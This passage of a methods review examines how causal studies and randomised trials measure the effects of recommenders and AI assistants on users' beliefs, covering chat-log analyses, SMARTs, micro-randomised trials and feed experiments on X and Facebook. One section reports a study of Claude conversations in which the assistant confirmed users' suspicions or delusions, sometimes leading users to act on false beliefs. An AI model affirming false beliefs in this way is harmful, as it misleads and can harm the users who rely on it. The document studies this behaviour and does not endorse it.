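In *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference*, Cai, Feng and colleagues (2023) assume that recommendations can change preferences. They study how recommending one item to a user affects the probability that she later clicks on another. Their main dataset, from Microsoft News, covers 750,000 users, 29,000 articles and 98 million exposures.

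For each pair of articles, the researchers compared users who had already received a recommendation for the first article with users who had not. News goes out of date quickly, so they compared users within short periods. They also matched users on how often they clicked overall and in the first article's category.

Matching reduced the differences between the two groups but didn't eliminate them. Their overall click rates differed significantly in 51% of comparisons without any adjustment and in 19% with both adjustments. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

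Cai and colleagues then looked at pairs of similar articles, defining similarity by how many readers the two shared. Recommending one article raised the probability of a click on the other by an average of 0.75 percentage points. Users clicked on about 4% of the articles they saw, so this is a relative increase of nearly a fifth. The average was 1.24 points for pairs in the same category and 0.24 points for other pairs. Cai and colleagues conclude that recommendations on Microsoft News unavoidably reinforce users' existing preferences.

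That conclusion is too strong, because hidden differences in taste could produce the same pattern. Suppose the system recommends a football article mainly to football fans. Matching users on their clicks in the sports category would not distinguish these fans from tennis fans. The football fans would click more on a second football article whether or not they had seen the first, and the two articles would count as similar because the same fans read both. Recorded propensities would help rule this out. Cai and colleagues chose not to estimate propensities, because doing so for every pair of articles is slow and imprecise.

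Even a correct estimate would describe only the effect of one recommendation on one kind of click. Someone who has read about a court case may click on a story about the verdict because she now knows the background, without caring more about crime news in general.

### Audits of recommenders

An audit tests how a recommender responds to different user behaviour. Vibhhu Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, use audits to measure user agency, meaning a person's power over her own recommendations. One measure, reachability, is the highest probability of being recommended a particular item that a user could achieve by changing her ratings. If Dana could raise her chance of getting a cooking video from 1% to 60% by rating five clips differently, she would have a lot of control over her feed. A second measure,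 instability, is how much another user could change her recommendations by changing his own ratings.

The researchers tested two recommenders on a million film ratings from 6,040 people. One used matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers, and the other used a neural network. Matrix factorisation gave users more control, but it also made their recommendations easier for other users to alter. In the results, users could increase an item's probability of being recommended by a larger factor when recommendations were less random, which is inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that randomness increases users' control.

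These audits compare the same recommender's output with and without a change in ratings, so they support causal claims about recommendations. In the diagram of Dana's feed, they measure the effect shown by the arrow from her clicks to the next week's clips, but none of the effects on her views.

Researchers who cannot run a company's recommender can test it with automated accounts, as in the TikTok audit described earlier. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) similarly tested Twitter's friend recommender, which suggests accounts to follow. The researchers tracked how the automated accounts' networks grew and collected 1.3 million tweets from the 7,693 users those accounts followed. Accounts that took the recommender's suggestions ended up with less polarised networks than accounts that found new people to follow through social endorsement. Their networks were also less polarised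 than those of 928 comparable real users.

If the automated accounts were otherwise alike, comparing them supports a causal claim about how each way of choosing whom to follow affects a network. The comparison with real users is weaker evidence, because real people may have built their networks over years and for personal reasons. Neither comparison can show an effect on beliefs, since automated accounts have none. Real users may also ignore suggestions that an automated account would accept.

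### Chat logs and the diversity of ideas

Logs of conversations with assistants contain more evidence about beliefs than click logs do, because users sometimes write what they think. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used such logs in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to look for a feedback loop across many users. Companies train chatbots partly on what people write. If a chatbot repeats popular ideas to its users, and the company trains the next version on their replies, the range of ideas could narrow.

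Qiu and colleagues first describe the loop mathematically. A group of *N* members, consisting of *N* − 1 people and one AI system, tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person has some evidence of her own and also hears the AI's estimate, which already draws on everyone's opinions, including hers. She treats it as independent evidence and so counts her own opinion twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, relative to its face value, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group never converges on the truth if

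(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues add that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking could counteract the loop. They also used a language model to simulate 100 people consulting an authority about four controversial questions. The simulated people's views converged near one extreme on every question.

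For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and scored how diverse these were, from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated).

Qiu and colleagues compared trends before and after the website switched to a new version of the model. They used a regression kink design, a method for detecting a sudden change in the slope of a trend. For example, if diversity fell by 0.001 a week before a switch and by 0.003 a week afterwards, the estimated effect would be an extra fall of 0.002 a week. The design assumes that any other influence on diversity changes smoothly around the date of the switch.

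On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. Overall, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to check that the change did not just reflect different people using the site. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two falls were statistically significant.

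This is weak evidence of a causal effect. Nobody stayed on the old version as a control group, and with only three switches, a coincidence such as the start of a university term could have affected the result. Testing for similar kinks on dates without a switch would show how often they appear by chance. Even if the new versions caused the change, they could have done so through differences in ability or style instead of training on users' ideas. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor guide to what they believe. Someone may stop asking about religion without changing her faith. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and recommend randomised trials.

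### Signs of harm in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Claude was distorting individual users' beliefs, values or actions. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its own conversations with users from one week in December 2025. In a validation test, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

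The main ratings measure "disempowerment potential", the risk of harm rather than harm itself. For example, an assistant that confirms a delusion creates a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. Conversations with severe potential for this kind of distortion made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

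In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the risk usually grew as the conversation went on. Users asked the assistant to confirm a suspicion, it agreed, and they added more claims. This looks like a feedback loop within a single conversation. But there is no record of what the same people would have believed if the assistant had disagreed, or if they had talked to a friend or searched the web instead.

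The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had acted on a false belief that the assistant had supported. They think this is probably a lower bound on how common such harm is, because many people never return to report what happened. However, the figure could overstate how much of this harm the assistant caused, since some of these users might have adopted the same belief and acted on it anyway.

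To study change over time, Sharma, McCain and colleagues classified another 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. It rose even within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But users may have become more willing to disclose personal problems, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers do not attribute the increase to any particular model.

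These comparisons are between topics, types of user or months, not between people who used Claude and similar people who did not. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether the same person returned every day for a month. The study shows how often worrying conversations occur, which would help in designing a trial, but it does not estimate a cumulative effect.

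### G-methods with beliefs as the outcome

A limited search of preprints found no study that applies a g-method to recommender or assistant logs with users' beliefs as the outcome, though one may exist elsewhere.

*Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) estimates whether seeing social media posts with a certain political stance makes users more likely to express that stance later. The researchers had no record of what the platform showed anyone, so they counted users as exposed if accounts those users had previously retweeted had posted something with that stance. They then trained one model on posts by exposed users and another on posts by unexposed users, and used each to predict what the other group would have posted with the opposite exposure.

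These predictions are valid only if the models account for why some users were exposed and others were not. People tend to retweet accounts they already agree with, so this is hard to do, as Eckles and Bakshy's Facebook experiment showed. Expressing a stance in public is also different from holding it.

The closest precedent for using a g-method comes from research on election campaigns. Matthew Blackwell (2013), in *A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science*, studied negative advertising in US statewide elections between 2000 and 2006. Candidates who are behind in the polls may attack their opponents, and the attacks may then change the polls. The polls are therefore a time-varying confounder, like Dana's clicks. Blackwell adjusted for them with inverse probability weighting and found, in contrast to earlier research, that negative advertising helped candidates who were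 not incumbents.

Blackwell's approach works only if the analyst has recorded every important confounder. *Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (2021) relaxes this requirement for confounders that stay constant over time. Its method gives each unit, such as a candidate or a user, its own baseline probability of exposure. A lasting interest in politics, for example, would raise the number of political clips Dana sees every week, so her usual level of exposure can partly stand in for that interest. The method needs many observations of each user, and it doesn't help if the hidden confounder changes, as it would if Dana became more worried about immigration over the summer.

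Applying Blackwell's design to a feed would also require repeated surveys of its users to replace the polls and election results.

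## Trials that randomise the same user repeatedly

Random assignment avoids the confounding that weakens studies of usage logs, but a trial that assigns people only once, at the start, measures only the average effect of the assignment. Suppose half the participants get an agreeable assistant for a month and the other half get a cautious one that questions what they tell it. The trial can show that the agreeable assistant moves people's views further, but not whether switching to the cautious one after two weeks would have undone the change, or whether agreement matters more on days when someone is lonely.

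Researchers can answer those questions by randomising each person again during the month. They then know the probability of every exposure they compare, so sequential exchangeability and positivity hold by design.

### Re-randomising people whose views have moved

Murphy (2005) proposes the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*. In her example, people with alcohol dependence start on either medication or behavioural therapy. Two months later, the trial randomises those who still drink heavily either to switch treatments or to receive a stepped-up combination. It randomises the others to telephone monitoring with or without counselling.

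Testing each stage in a separate trial could give the wrong answer, because the first treatment affects who still needs help. Murphy imagines that stepping up works better than switching for people with structured lives and worse for people with chaotic ones. Medication fails 30% of both groups, while therapy fails 10% of people with structured lives and 50% of people with chaotic ones. Stepping up then leads to more days without alcohol than switching among people whom medication failed (20% against 17.5%), but fewer among people whom therapy failed (13.3% against 15.8%), because most people in that second group have chaotic lives.

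A trial of assistants could use the same design. Suppose researchers randomly give 800 people an agreeable or a cautious assistant, and survey their views on immigration at the start and after two weeks. If someone's answer has moved by at least half a point in either direction, a second coin toss decides whether that person keeps the same style or switches. Everyone else keeps the style they have. A survey after four weeks measures how far each person has moved from their first answer. The results might look like this:

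| Group | First style | Moved by week two? | Style in weeks three and four | People | Average final shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agreeable | No | Agreeable | 240 | 0.2 |
| B | Agreeable | Yes | Agreeable | 80 | 1.5 |
| C | Agreeable | Yes | Cautious | 80 | 0.9 |
| D | Cautious | No | Cautious | 320 | 0.2 |
| E | Cautious | Yes | Cautious | 40 | 1.0 |
| F | Cautious | Yes | Agreeable | 40 | 1.4 |

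These six groups allow the researchers to compare four policies:

| Policy | Groups | Average final shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable throughout | A and B | 0.72 |
| Agreeable, then cautious if views move | A and C | 0.48 |
| Cautious throughout | D and E | 0.36 |
| Cautious, then agreeable if views move | D and F | 0.44 |

Group A counts towards two policies because both policies treat people the same way if their views don't change. Among people who started with the agreeable assistant, 60% kept their views and 40% changed them, so the average for "agreeable throughout" is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.72. Pooling groups A and B would give 0.53, because the second coin toss assigned half of the people whose views changed to group C. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by counting each person in group B twice.

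An ordinary two-group trial would have measured only the 0.36-point difference between using an agreeable assistant throughout and using a cautious one throughout. The SMART also shows that switching people to the cautious style once their views move prevents a third of the shift. That comparison is fair because a coin toss decided who went into group B and who went into group C. Comparing group B with group E would be unfair, because people whose views move even with a cautious assistant may be unusually impressionable.

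This trial would provide no evidence about switching people whose views had not changed, because it would not switch any of them. Most SMARTs have this limitation. Egesa, Bonnett and colleagues (2025), in *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards*, found that 62 of 80 trials re-randomised only people who had not responded to the first treatment, while ten re-randomised people regardless of their response. Researchers who expect beliefs to change slowly have a reason to re-randomise everyone, since someone whose beliefs haven't changed after two weeks may still change them later.

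### Randomising individual exposures

A micro-randomised trial randomises each person every time the system might act, which can be hundreds of times. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues designed one for HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking (*Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, 2015). Five times a day for six weeks, the app decides at random whether to suggest some activity, unless the person is driving or already walking. A wristband then counts the person's steps.

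Such trials usually estimate what statisticians now call a causal excursion effect. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, define it as

E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Sₜ]

For an assistant, the 1 and 0 could stand for an agreeable and a cautious reply at time *t*, and Yₜ₊₁ for the user's attitude shortly afterwards. Āₜ₋₁ is the sequence of earlier replies, as the trial assigned them. Sₜ is any variable the researcher wants to break the results down by, such as the day of the study or whether the user feels lonely. The effect is therefore that of a brief departure, or excursion, from the trial's policy for assigning replies.

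The formula doesn't fix the earlier replies, so the effect is an average over the histories that this policy produces. Researchers don't have to estimate a separate effect for every possible history, but the result depends on the policy. Suppose an agreeable reply moves a user by 0.10 points if the previous reply was cautious, but by only 0.02 if it was agreeable. If the trial makes half of all replies agreeable, the excursion effect is 0.06. If it makes 90% of them agreeable, the effect is 0.028, even though users react in the same way. Boruvka and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting the treatment probabilities with the estimate.

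*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 25 psychotherapy students over five weeks. The students practised by talking to patients simulated by a language model. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities. These differed in whether they included feedback from an AI model, and in whether they asked students to reflect on particular things they had said or on the whole session. The typical student was randomised seven times.

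Students rated the simplest activity, general reflection without feedback, 4.61 out of 7 for usefulness. Combining AI feedback with reflection on particular remarks raised the rating by 1.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29), but neither feature had a clear effect alone. Students gave ratings after only 91 of 171 sessions, and those who skipped the rating may have thought less of the activity. The combination that students rated highest also reduced one skill, the use of strong questions, in the next practice session, so immediate ratings can be a poor guide to effects even a few days later.

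Most micro-randomised trials measure outcomes soon after each exposure, when the effect of a single message is easiest to detect. Boruvka and colleagues also define effects several steps later, which average over the exposures in between. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) extends this to an outcome at the end of a study and applies it to data from 37 HeartSteps users. On average, sending one suggestion during the first five weeks raised daily steps in week six by an estimated 69 (confidence interval −107 to 245). The estimate was 344 steps for a suggestion at the start (−74 to 761) and declined for later suggestions. Qian concludes that early suggestions may matter more for forming habits, but these intervals are also compatible with no effect at any time.

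### Why alternating conditions fails when beliefs carry over

A trial can switch each user between systems, so that each person serves as their own comparison. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study that each day randomly assigns every participant to one of five systems for writing motivational messages. The switchback experiment, an older version of the idea, repeatedly turns a treatment on and off. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace it to studies that alternated the diets of dairy cows to see how much milk they gave. Online marketplaces now use it to test pricing and matching rules on a whole city at a time, which avoids interference between customers.

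The method becomes unreliable when the effect of one period carries over into the next. Suppose each day with an agreeable assistant adds 0.1 points to Dana's support for tighter borders, 90% of the accumulated shift survives each day, and a cautious assistant has no effect. If Dana used the agreeable assistant every day, her support would level off 1 point above its starting level. If researchers instead alternated the two assistants weekly, her support would eventually average 0.546 points above its starting level in agreeable weeks and 0.454 in cautious weeks. The difference of 0.09 is less than a tenth of the true cumulative effect. If shifts never faded and the agreeable assistant came first, her support would average 0.3 points lower in agreeable weeks than in cautious ones.

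A micro-randomised trial that assigns each user by coin toss every day would find an effect of 0.1 points. This is the correct effect of one day's exposure, because each toss is independent of what came before, but it is a tenth of the cumulative effect.

Hu and Wager recommend discarding observations made soon after each switch. In Dana's case, using only the last day of each week would raise the estimate to 0.35, and using only the last day of each month-long period would raise it to 0.92. Hu and Wager's proofs assume that the influence of past treatment fades exponentially, and they note that this rules out effects that accumulate or persist. Researchers studying lasting changes in belief want to measure those effects. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) also lists significant carry-over among the conditions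 that may make the design unsuitable.

### Long-term holdout groups

Companies can avoid carry-over between conditions by keeping a random group of users on one version for months or years while other users get another. The users who don't get the change are called a holdout group. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected examples at a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities.

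In one experiment, Facebook removed some quality signals, including ones that penalised clickbait, from the formula that ranked posts for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments found that results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. But effects often change in size. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. All these outcomes were business metrics, so they do not show how often effects on beliefs grow or reverse.

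A holdout randomises users only once, so it can't show which exposures mattered. Surveying both groups every month would at least show when their beliefs began to diverge. Companies also keep changing their products, so a two-year comparison may cover many changes at once. Sigerson and colleagues list evolving treatments among the field's open problems.

### When short-term measures can stand in for long-term outcomes

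Most companies predict the long-term effect from short-term measures, called surrogates, instead of waiting two years. A common method, the surrogate index, uses a model built from past data to predict the long-term outcome from several early measures. Analysts then compare the predictions for the two groups in a new experiment.

This works only under strong assumptions. The main one, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures, as *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) explains. Among people with the same early measures, knowing their treatment should then not improve the prediction of the long-term outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) adds comparability, the assumption that early measures predict the long-term outcome in the same way in the new experiment as in the past data. The past relationship must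 also be causal. For example, people who use an app heavily this week may use it heavily next year just because they have more free time.

Suppose two assistants each raise support for tighter borders by 0.3 points after a week. In past experiments, 40% of the initial shift remained after six months, so the model predicts a six-month effect of 0.12 points for both. But one assistant gives reasons that people remember, and 60% of its effect remains (0.18 points). The other relies on flattery, and 20% remains (0.06 points). A survey of attitudes after one week violates surrogacy because it shows the same shift for both assistants, even though their six-month effects differ. Asking people to explain their views might help, if those who can give reasons keep their new views for longer.

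Researchers can check a surrogate only against experiments that ran long enough to measure the real outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have a large, representative collection of such experiments, even for business metrics, and conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. Researchers studying beliefs would first have to build such a collection.

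### What the designs cost

In *MCMTC*, Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter (2022) suggest using a SMART when the relevant conditions change over weeks or months, and a micro-randomised trial when they change over hours or days. The two kinds of trial differ greatly in size.

Murphy's formula for a SMART with two options at each of two stages gives a total sample of at most

*n* = 8 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *d*²

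where *d* is the difference between two policies with different first treatments, in SD units. The other numbers give a 90% chance of detecting that difference, with a 10% risk of a false positive. Detecting 0.25 SD takes 1,097 people. Detecting 0.12 SD, the size of the shift in the X trial, takes about 4,760, twice as many as a trial that randomises people once. The completed SMARTs that Egesa and colleagues reviewed had a median of 360 participants, enough by this formula to detect only differences of about 0.44 SD. They lasted a median of 12 months, and a median of 17.5% of participants dropped out in the second stage.

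Micro-randomised trials need far fewer people because they compare each person's responses at many different moments. Liao and colleagues calculate that HeartSteps would need 42 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average immediate effect of 0.10 SD, if participants were available half the time. It would need 155 people to detect an effect of 0.05 SD. A wristband can count steps without interrupting anyone, but researchers have to ask people about their beliefs. If they randomised and asked people once a day instead of five times, they would need about 190 people to detect 0.10 SD, by the same formula.

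A switchback needs enough switches as well as enough measurements. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that the design can produce many observations but relatively few independent treatment assignments. If each period must last a month for earlier effects to fade, as in Dana's case, ten periods take ten months.

A holdout needs about as many people as any other trial with a single randomisation, roughly 2,400 to detect an effect of 0.12 SD at Murphy's error rates. Large platforms can easily find that many users, but they have to keep each user on the same version and keep surveying them for as long as the effect might take to appear.

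## Field experiments on social media feeds

Most field experiments on feeds give each user one version of the feed for weeks or months and measure its effect over that period. But participants have already used the feed for years, and the results depend on how much that earlier use still influences them.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with independent academics on a series of experiments. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) describes four papers from the collaboration. For one of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for a sample of consenting users.

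These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. Yet the researchers detected no change in political attitudes or polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists similar null results from Facebook and Instagram experiments that reduced reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political advertisements.

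These results are good evidence that changing the feed for existing users had little effect on the attitudes measured. They are weaker evidence that ranked feeds had never influenced those users, because every participant had already used one.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so Gauthier and colleagues could study the effects of switching in either direction without the company's help. Between July and September that year, they randomly assigned active US users to one of the feeds for an average of seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the trial and 3,759 had used the algorithmic one.

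The table shows the effect of switching feeds compared with staying on the original one. Positive numbers in the first four rows are shifts towards conservative or pro-Kremlin positions. Affective polarisation means warmth towards one's own party combined with coldness towards the other.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and news attitudes | 0.12 SD | 0.02 SD |
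| Policy priorities | 0.11 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 SD | 0.01 SD |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarisation, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. For example, among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The 95% confidence interval for the overall shift in attitudes from switching the algorithm on runs from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the true effect could be small or fairly large. The effect seems to come mostly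 from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

To find out what the algorithm changed, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The share of conservative posts rose from 15% to 17%, and that of liberal posts only from 32% to 33%.

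Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two groups, although a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other wouldn't prove a difference on their own. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, attitudes would have moved 0.12 SD in the liberal direction, but they moved 0.02 SD in the conservative direction. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.05 SD for this gap of 0.14 SD.

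### Why switching off is a poor test of past influence

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to accounts that people started following under the algorithm, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed. Consistent with this, switching the algorithm on raised the share of conservative posts in participants' feeds, while switching it off didn't significantly lower it. However, only 599 people provided feed data at the end of the trial.

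This can be written in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y(1,0) be a user's attitude after years of the algorithmic feed followed by seven weeks of the chronological one, and define Y(1,1) and Y(0,0) in the same way. The cumulative effect of using the algorithm throughout is

E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(0,0)] = {E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(1,0)]} + {E[Y(1,0)] − E[Y(0,0)]}

Switching the algorithm off for existing users measures only the first difference on the right, which is the effect of the last seven weeks. The second difference is what remains of the earlier years' influence. Suppose years of the algorithmic feed have raised Dana's support for tighter borders by 0.5 points. Posts from accounts she now follows sustain 0.45 points of that increase, and posts from other accounts sustain the other 0.05. Switching her to the chronological feed would remove only the second part, lowering her support by 0.05 points,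 or 0.02 SD. A trial with a few thousand people would probably not detect a change that small, and researchers might conclude that the algorithm had never affected her.

The same reasoning could explain the null results at Meta. It also fits experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, since leaving removes posts from followed accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced polarisation, and another from 2020 in which self-reported support for Trump fell, though not by enough to meet the preregistered significance threshold.

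However, participants had chosen their original feed, so the comparison between switching the algorithm on and switching it off isn't fully randomised. Most had kept X's default, while the chronological users had rejected it. Someone who likes to control what she sees might both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly when an algorithm selects her posts. The asymmetry could then reflect differences between the two groups rather than a lasting influence of the algorithm.

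The researchers tried to rule this out in two ways. They reweighted each group to match the other's recorded characteristics, such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained. They also used those characteristics to predict who would choose the chronological feed, and found that the effects did not vary significantly with the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that neither check accounts for traits they didn't record, such as a desire for control.

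People who started following conservative accounts also can't explain the whole shift in attitudes. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the average shift of 0.12 SD had come only from that extra 3.7% of people, they would have moved by more than 3 SD on average, which isn't credible. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more. Posts that the algorithm inserted could also have changed opinions directly, and those opinions may last without further exposure.

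A sequential trial could separate these explanations. Researchers could move chronological users to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, then randomly return half of them to the chronological feed. If the returning users kept their new opinions, a difference between kinds of people couldn't explain it. Asking a random subset of them to unfollow the accounts they had added would test how much those accounts matter.

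### Assigning people accounts to follow

In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and randomised which accounts to recommend to them. From August to December 2024, the researchers encouraged some participants to follow five progressive-minded video creators. Some of these creators mostly made political videos, while others mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion and mentioned politics occasionally. A placebo group got recommendations for creators who almost never discussed politics, and another group got no recommendations.

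Recommendations alone had only a modest effect on viewing, so the main results come from participants who could also earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator over the period.

Around the election, people assigned to progressive-minded creators held policy views about 0.1 SD more liberal than those of the placebo group, partly because the placebo group became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think the placebo group shifted because the quizzes increased total social media use by about 10% at a time when right-leaning content was prominent. A placebo that seems neutral can therefore change beliefs if it makes people spend longer on a platform.

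The differences in attitudes were smaller in January 2025 than around the election. But when participants chose causes to donate to that month, those assigned to progressive-minded creators still favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than either comparison group. They also kept watching the creators after the payments stopped. This supports part of the explanation for the X results, since people can keep watching accounts they were first prompted to follow, and those accounts can influence their politics.

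The experiment found less evidence of a feedback loop, as following the assigned creators did not significantly change the political mix of the other content people watched. Feeds adapted quickly in the TikTok audit described earlier, but its automated accounts rewatched and liked every matching video. A few dozen videos from assigned creators may be too weak a signal among everything else a person watches.

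The quizzes made people pay more attention than they otherwise might have, which makes it hard to say how large the effect would be in everyday use. But people who find a creator on their own probably trust that creator more, so Chmel and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be a lower bound.

### Re-ranking feeds for months

Researchers can also change a feed's ranking without the platform's cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. According to Stray and colleagues, moving such posts down for ten days reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree feeling thermometer. People use this scale to rate how warmly they feel towards each party, and affective polarisation is measured as the gap between their ratings of their own party and the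 other.

Stray and colleagues extended this approach to Facebook, X and Reddit for about six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- doing the same while moving down insults, outrage and similar content;
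- replacing some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties;
- adding news from credible and politically varied sources.

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD compared with the normal ranking. The gap on the feeling thermometer fell by 1.5 degrees, which the researchers compare with an average US increase of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The estimated effect was in the same direction for every ranking, but statistically significant only for the one that also demoted outrage (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD). Support for partisan violence, empathy towards the other party and knowledge of the news didn't significantly change. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and spent a little less time on Facebook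 and Reddit but a little more on X.

Polarisation was one of ten primary outcomes the researchers registered in advance. If the rankings had no effect on anything and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still cross the 5% significance threshold about 40% of the time. The polarisation result would therefore be weak on its own, but it is more convincing because all five estimates point the same way and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect.

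Dropout is a more serious problem. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 5,700 in the one before the election and 3,739 in the last one, in January. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, and the people who left had similar recorded characteristics to those who stayed. But a small difference in who left could produce an effect this small. Suppose a ranking caused 5% of its users to leave, and their hostility to the other party would have risen by 0.5 SD, while the control group lost 5% who were typical of everyone else. The remaining users would then differ by about 0.026 SD even if the ranking had changed nobody's feelings.

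The extension also didn't work on phones. The researchers recruited people who used a desktop computer for at least 30% of their social media use, so many participants may have seen the normal ranking most of the time. Changing the ranking on phones too could have a larger effect.

There is no sign that the reduction in polarisation kept growing. By the last survey, most participants had used the new rankings for three or four months. If the effect Piccardi and colleagues found had repeated every ten days without fading, it would have reached about 25 degrees after four months, but Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 1.5 degrees. The comparison is rough because the two experiments changed different posts on different platforms, but it makes steady accumulation hard to believe.

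Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect had levelled off, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. Separate estimates for November and January would test this more directly. The January survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so showing that the effect lasts without them would require another survey some time after people returned to their normal feeds.

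Experiments on YouTube recommendations have studied much shorter exposure. Liu and colleagues found that it had limited effects on polarisation (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). Stray and colleagues place this work among studies that use simulated platforms, and warn that such findings may not carry over to ordinary use. A small effect from brief exposure also doesn't rule out a larger one after months, and studies of a single conversation with an AI assistant have the same limitation.

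### When the recommender learns from an experiment

Ending an intervention doesn't necessarily return the feed to what it would have been without it. On X, the accounts people followed while using the algorithmic feed could preserve the algorithm's influence after the intervention ended. A recommender model can also prolong an intervention's effects if it trains on what people did during the experiment.

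*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a 2022 campaign to reduce late-night use of one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking score of these videos for a random group of users. Each user received at most one boosted video, because the platform stopped the boost once one had appeared in their feed.

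During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and total use rose by 2.18%. Only 18% of the treatment group had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost ended. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared.

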